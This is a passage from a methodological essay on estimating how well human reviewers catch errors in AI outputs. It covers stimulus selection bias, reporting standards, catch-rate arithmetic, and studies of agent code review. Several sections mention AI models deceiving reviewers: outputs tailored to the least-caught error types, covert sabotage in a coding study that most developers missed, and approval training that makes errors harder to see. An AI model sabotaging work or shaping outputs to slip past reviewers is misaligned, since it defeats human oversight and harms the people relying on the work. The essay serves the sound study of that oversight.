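The variance formula and the models behind it measure how uncertain the results are for other items like those in the study, but they don't correct a biased choice of items. Simonsohn objects that earlier work on these methods paid little attention to how researchers choose items and implicitly assumed that any set is a representative sample. He wants researchers to choose items that isolate a cause rather than represent a population.

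Curation can make a biased result look more precise. In the earlier example, a researcher with perfect judgment who kept the most convincing of every ten images lowered the average catch rate from 75% to about 56.5%. Catch rates also vary less among the chosen images, with a standard deviation of about 7 points instead of 12. With 100 such images and many participants, the study would report a catch rate of 56.5% with a margin of about ±1.4 points, although the generator's true rate is 18.5 points higher.

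Judd and colleagues describe a milder version of this trade-off. Researchers who study faces often edit out beards and other distinctive features, which reduces the variation between items and increases power. The results then apply only to faces without those features.

The formula also assumes that items are drawn independently. A hundred images from ten prompts contain less information than a hundred images from a hundred prompts, because images from the same prompt tend to be similarly convincing. Suppose the standard deviation between images is 15 points and prompts account for half of the variance. With ten images from each of ten prompts, the item part of the standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 for one image from each of a hundred prompts. The analysis then needs a random effect for prompts as well as for images. The same reasoning applies to generators, but few studies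 use enough of them to estimate how much generators vary. It is usually safer to report each generator separately and limit the conclusion to those tested.

### What to report

Readers can judge whether a set of items is biased only if they know where it came from. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* describes item selection in psychology as typically "unsystematic, undocumented, and irreproducible", and proposes a disclosure form for researchers who use its selection procedure. A report on a study of AI outputs should contain the following.

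- **Model and date:** the exact version of each model, its settings and when it produced the outputs.
- **Prompts:** the full text of every prompt, who or what wrote it, and how many versions the researchers tried first.
- **Numbers generated and kept:** both figures for each model and prompt.
- **Selection:** who chose the items, by what rule, and whether they had already seen how people judged them. The same information is needed for human-made items.
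- **Exclusions:** every item that the researchers removed, with the reason and whether they removed it before or after seeing results.
- **Prevalence:** the share of items that were AI-made or flawed, and what participants knew about that share.
- **Ground truth:** how the researchers established the correct classification of each item, and how they handled doubtful cases.
- **Items and results:** all the items, with the number of right and wrong verdicts on each. Where privacy or copyright prevents the release of an item, the researchers can still publish its results and a description of it.

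## Estimating how well people can supervise models

Even a fully documented study measures only how well its participants judged its items. A company that wants to know how many of its AI system's errors its staff miss has different outputs, reviewers and deadlines. The company can still use published results if the participants did the same kind of task and it adjusts the results for the errors its own system makes.

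### Recognising AI text and catching its errors

Researchers sometimes treat the result of a detection task as evidence about oversight. In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) asked nine physicians and medical students whether medical reports came from a person or from Phi-4, a Microsoft language model. The participants were right 60% of the time. The paper concludes that human oversight alone is "no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors or misuse".

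The 60% figure is relevant to some kinds of misuse, such as a clinician secretly passing off AI text as their own. It doesn't show how well people find errors, because participants in the authorship test weren't asked to find any. A physician who signs AI-drafted reports already knows that a model wrote them. Rouhizadeh and colleagues recommend adding automated detection, and their classifier identified the author correctly 98% of the time. But such a classifier will flag accurate and inaccurate AI reports alike.

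Two studies of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, measured both skills. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, had 697 people judge tweets on topics such as vaccines and climate change. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed participants answers that doctors and GPT-3 had written to patients' questions. One group guessed who had written each answer, and another said whether it was valid.

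| Verdict | Tweets | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI items recognised as AI | 37% | about 52% |
| Human items mistaken for AI | 37% | 50% |
| Flawed AI items flagged as flawed | 89% | 13% |
| Sound AI items flagged as flawed | 16% | 5% |

People could not recognise AI authorship in either study (d′ was about zero), but they detected flaws much better in the tweets (d′ = 2.2) than in the medical answers (d′ = 0.5). People who cannot recognise AI authorship may therefore be either good or poor at overseeing AI outputs.

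The items probably explain much of the contrast. Many of the false tweets repeated well-known falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, while most participants lacked the knowledge to judge the medical answers. The "low accuracy" group of medical answers could also include an answer that three physicians marked "maybe" accurate and a fourth marked accurate, so some of the flaws that people missed may have been minor or doubtful.

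Recognising AI authorship doesn't seem to make people more critical of the content. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 students each read one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health. Those who realised that AI was involved rated its credibility 4.11 out of 7 on average, and those who thought two people were talking rated it 4.18. The content affected ratings much more. An accurate dialogue averaged 5.30, while two pseudoscientific ones averaged 3.73 and 3.36. The study used only one dialogue of each kind, so other dialogues might give different results.

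*Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that people distinguished a language model's legal advice from lawyers' advice better than chance. But when they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. The model's advice may have been just as good, so this preference doesn't show that they judged the advice poorly.

### From a study to a workplace

Once a reader has found studies of the right task, an estimate for a particular workplace takes five steps:

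1. Describe the setting: the model, the length of its tasks, who reviews them, and how much time and which tools the reviewers have.
2. Divide the model's errors into types that differ in how easily a reviewer can notice them.
3. Take a catch rate for each type from a study with similar items and conditions.
4. Weight each rate by how common that type is among the errors that reach reviewers.
5. Where no suitable study exists, use a range instead of a guess.

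The setting has to be described specifically, because details such as the reviewers' experience can change the catch rate considerably. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners repaired 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. A company with experienced reviewers shouldn't use the overall rate of 39%, but the 57.1% rate comes from only seven people.

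How many errors a reviewer catches also depends on how much time they have to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer caught none of the errors planted in financial statements when it couldn't look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. People may not follow the same curve, but a catch rate means little unless we know how much checking the reviewer could do.

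A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Studies should classify errors by what a reviewer has to do to find them. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked finished agent runs, some with a diagram of the agent's workflow. The diagram helped when the error was visible in the workflow's structure, but it helped little when the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, because the reviewer had to question that particular detail. A single "agent errors" category would combine two quite different catch rates.

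There is little data on how often each type of error occurs in practice. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a codebase written entirely by Claude. Claude was wrong in 5.7% of its responses that reported or verified a fact, 8.9% of those that explained how something worked, 10.7% of those that diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 20.6% of those that proposed a design fix. If it had given equal numbers of each type of response, design proposals would account for 45% of the errors, and a study that tested people only on factual statements would cover about an eighth of them.

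The frequencies have to describe what the reviewer sees. In the same project, 14.3% of the checked coding events introduced an error, but tests written by the AI caught these errors before the code was saved to the project's history. Weighting by the original error frequencies would overweight errors that no human needed to catch.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sorts the errors that reach its reviewers into three types. Studies have measured how often people catch two of them, visible and subtle errors, but nobody has tested people on the third.

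| Type of error | Share of all errors | Catch rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 60% | 90% | 54 points |
| Subtle | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Never tested | 10% | 0% to 100% | 0 to 10 points |
| All errors | 100% | | 66% to 76% |

If reviewers miss every untested error, they catch 66% of all errors (54% from visible errors plus 12% from subtle ones). If they catch every untested error, the rate is 76%. With equally skilled reviewers, a study that used only visible errors would report 90%, and one that used only subtle errors would report 40%.

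In general, the lower limit is the sum of share × catch rate over the tested types. The upper limit is that sum plus the total share of the untested types, so the width of the range equals the share of errors for which there is no evidence. Reporting the midpoint, 71%, would hide an assumption that reviewers catch half of the untested errors.

This range doesn't include uncertainty about the other numbers. If the 40% rate for subtle errors is off by ten points, the overall rate would shift by three points, because subtle errors are 30% of the total. The shares of each type of error may also be wrong. If 50% of errors were visible and 40% were subtle, the range would be 61% to 71%.

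To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the company also needs to know how common errors are. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs have one error each, reviewers approve between 12 and 17 flawed outputs. But if the untested errors are the dangerous ones, such as those that delete customers' data, the company needs the catch rate for that type, which could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### When a catch rate doesn't carry over

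The calculation assumes that reviewers at work catch each type of error as often as the participants did. This is more plausible when the types are narrow, because "code that mishandles refunds" will probably vary less in difficulty than "subtle bugs", but filling the table then takes more studies. Reviewers can still catch the same error less often at work if errors are much rarer there, which makes them less ready to flag one.

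A stronger model can make errors of the same type harder to see. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model on approval lowered catch rates by 18 to 24 points, even though both versions had failed the same questions. A stronger model may also make fewer visible errors, which changes the share of its errors that are visible.

Suppose that the company's next model makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 50. Visible errors are now 30% of the total, subtle ones 50% and untested ones 20%, and reviewers catch only 20% of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate falls to between 37% and 57%, but fewer errors get through, between 9 and 13 per 1,000 outputs. The lower catch rate means that supervision has become less effective, but it doesn't by itself mean that the new model is more dangerous to use.

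Longer work is harder to supervise even if the chance of catching each error stays the same. If a job contains five errors and a reviewer has an independent 70% chance of catching each, she catches all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Her chance of catching each error may also fall, because she has less time for each part and some errors only become visible when she compares distant parts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that AI code reviewers have more trouble detecting bugs that require this kind of comparison.

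When a model tailors its output to deceive the reviewer, the past frequencies of flaws no longer help, because the model can favour whichever kind reviewers catch least often. The relevant number in the example is then the lowest catch rate in the table, which is 40% among the tested types and possibly 0% for the untested one.

*Coding With "Enemy"* had more than 100 participants work on a coding task for about five hours with one of four AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the model also carried out sabotage. Most of the developers (94%) failed to detect it. The paper attributes the failures to minimal code review, a plausible cover story and too much trust in the agents. The result applies to deliberate sabotage, not to the mistakes these models make in ordinary use.

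### Minutes in the study, a day's work in practice

Participants usually judge small items, spending from about seven seconds per image in Pavão's experiment to about 50 minutes per answer in the CriticGPT study. However, AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much time even small items can take. Each task involved one short function, and participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than finding it. But if careful review takes 10.8 minutes per function, reviewing 50 such functions would take nine hours, which could remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

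Experiments with short outputs may still be a reasonable match for systems that run for only a few steps before a person intervenes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before intervention. The same study found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, so how often people catch errors matters for most of them.

Few studies have tested how well people can supervise long AI work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* says empirical research is only beginning to explore how users oversee AI in real settings. Researchers chose the outputs for the experiments and field data from 2025 and 2026 in quite different ways.

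### Real agent runs, picked by researchers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants could inspect the actions and screenshots of an agent that browsed the web.

In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. The errors occurred naturally, but the researchers had chosen the task partly because it sometimes caused errors.

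The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a text that cited evidence and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But each format had its own three questions, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants may therefore have done best with the checklist because it worked better or because its two wrong answers were easier to spot.

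The third study avoided this problem by balancing the questions between two interfaces. The researchers used real GPT-5 runs, half of them wrong, and preferred questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot. Participants had about five minutes for each. They were right 73% of the time with the standard interface and 77% with a new one that included the checklist.

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each interface, though with so few verdicts a moderate change in the catch rate could have gone unnoticed. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because false alarms fell from two to none. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures might think that the new interface had helped people find errors. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

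### Code that had already passed tests

Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a software project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four of them to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). All the changes in the main analysis had passed an automatic test. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

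METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Some maintainers may have been stricter than their predecessors, and some decisions may depend on taste.

The result shows that experienced reviewers can reject a lot of code that tests accept. It doesn't give a catch rate, because many rejections were for code quality rather than functional errors, and there was no independent check of which changes were acceptable. The changes were also small enough for a maintainer to read in full, averaging about 17 lines in the sample of human solutions.

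### Whatever agents submitted

Field data come closest to including every output rather than a researcher's selection. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. Of those with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316 and both reviewed 4,034.

People therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of all pull requests. If they caught 70% of the errors in those, and errors were equally common in the rest, recorded human review would catch only 11% of all errors. Human review as a whole may catch more, because maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a comment. An estimate for a workplace has to include the share of outputs that anyone reads, because a catch rate from an experiment covers only the outputs that people check.

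*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes stayed the same size, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell. The paper suggests that reviewers became used to approving agents' work as their workload grew.

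Reviewers might also have learned to give agents better instructions or more suitable tasks, so that more of the code deserved approval. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody established which changes contained errors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related criticism that repository studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

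### The case that supervision is weaker than studies suggest

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons why errors in AI-generated research may be especially hard to spot. The errors may not resemble human ones, training on human feedback favours work that looks correct, and agents can produce so much that reviewers have to hurry.

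Common choices of test items may make people look better at supervising models than they are. Experiments often use short outputs with known answers, include a high share of flawed items, and test people on errors that another reviewer has already caught.

The most striking evidence for this view is that 94% of participants missed sabotage, but the items in that study were designed to deceive. The habituation data come from ordinary work, but they measure approval rather than errors. The experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary mistakes. Its participants missed 46% of the wrong answers, even though half of all answers were wrong and checking them was their only job. But the researchers had chosen questions that were hard to verify, so people might do better on an agent's average task.

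### The case that it is stronger

Other item choices make people look worse at supervision than they are. Dissanayake and colleagues calculated the 39% using only silent defects that had passed the required checks, and their participants worked on unfamiliar tasks that at least one participant considered low stakes. A developer who has maintained the same program for years may know what to test.

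People can also improve quickly. In that experiment, they repaired 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. One participant then suspected "a trap", so part of the improvement may reflect suspicion. The improvement may also be short-lived. Participants repaired 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. Reviewers at work who seldom learn what they missed may not improve this way.

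Studies of finished software offer some support. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to their origins and found that agents' merged changes were not associated with a higher risk of defects than human ones. Its sample includes only changes that projects accepted. This is appropriate for judging what gets through review, but it can't show how many errors reviewers caught. The same result could also arise if agents received easier tasks or if many of their bugs remained undiscovered.

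Human reviewers also seem to spend more effort on agents' code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have examined the AI-written code more closely, or there may have been more to correct.

AI reviewers may catch some of what people miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best one found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging a change and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The lower figure better indicates what an AI reviewer adds, because the original reviewers had missed those bugs. If a person catches 70% of the errors and an AI reviewer finds 64.2% of the rest, together they catch 89%.

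That calculation is optimistic because the test leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and because the AI reviewer's comments help only if someone acts on them. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Many of the ignored suggestions may have been unimportant or wrong, so the 16.6% isn't the share of real bugs that people would fix.

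### Checking approved work

The stronger reading is best supported for visible errors in small, tested changes, while the weaker one is more convincing for long work, rare errors and deliberate deception. A company can find out which reading describes its own reviewers by having specialists recheck a random sample of work those reviewers approved.

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 long agent jobs. They flag 100 as flawed, 60 of them correctly, and approve the other 900. Specialists recheck 100 of the approved jobs and find flaws in three, which suggests 27 flawed jobs among all 900. The estimated catch rate is 60 ÷ (60 + 27), or 69%.

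Three flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of approved jobs with flaws runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 44% to 91%. Rechecking more jobs would narrow the range but could be expensive if each takes a specialist a day. The specialists may also miss flaws, which would make the true catch rate lower than the estimate.
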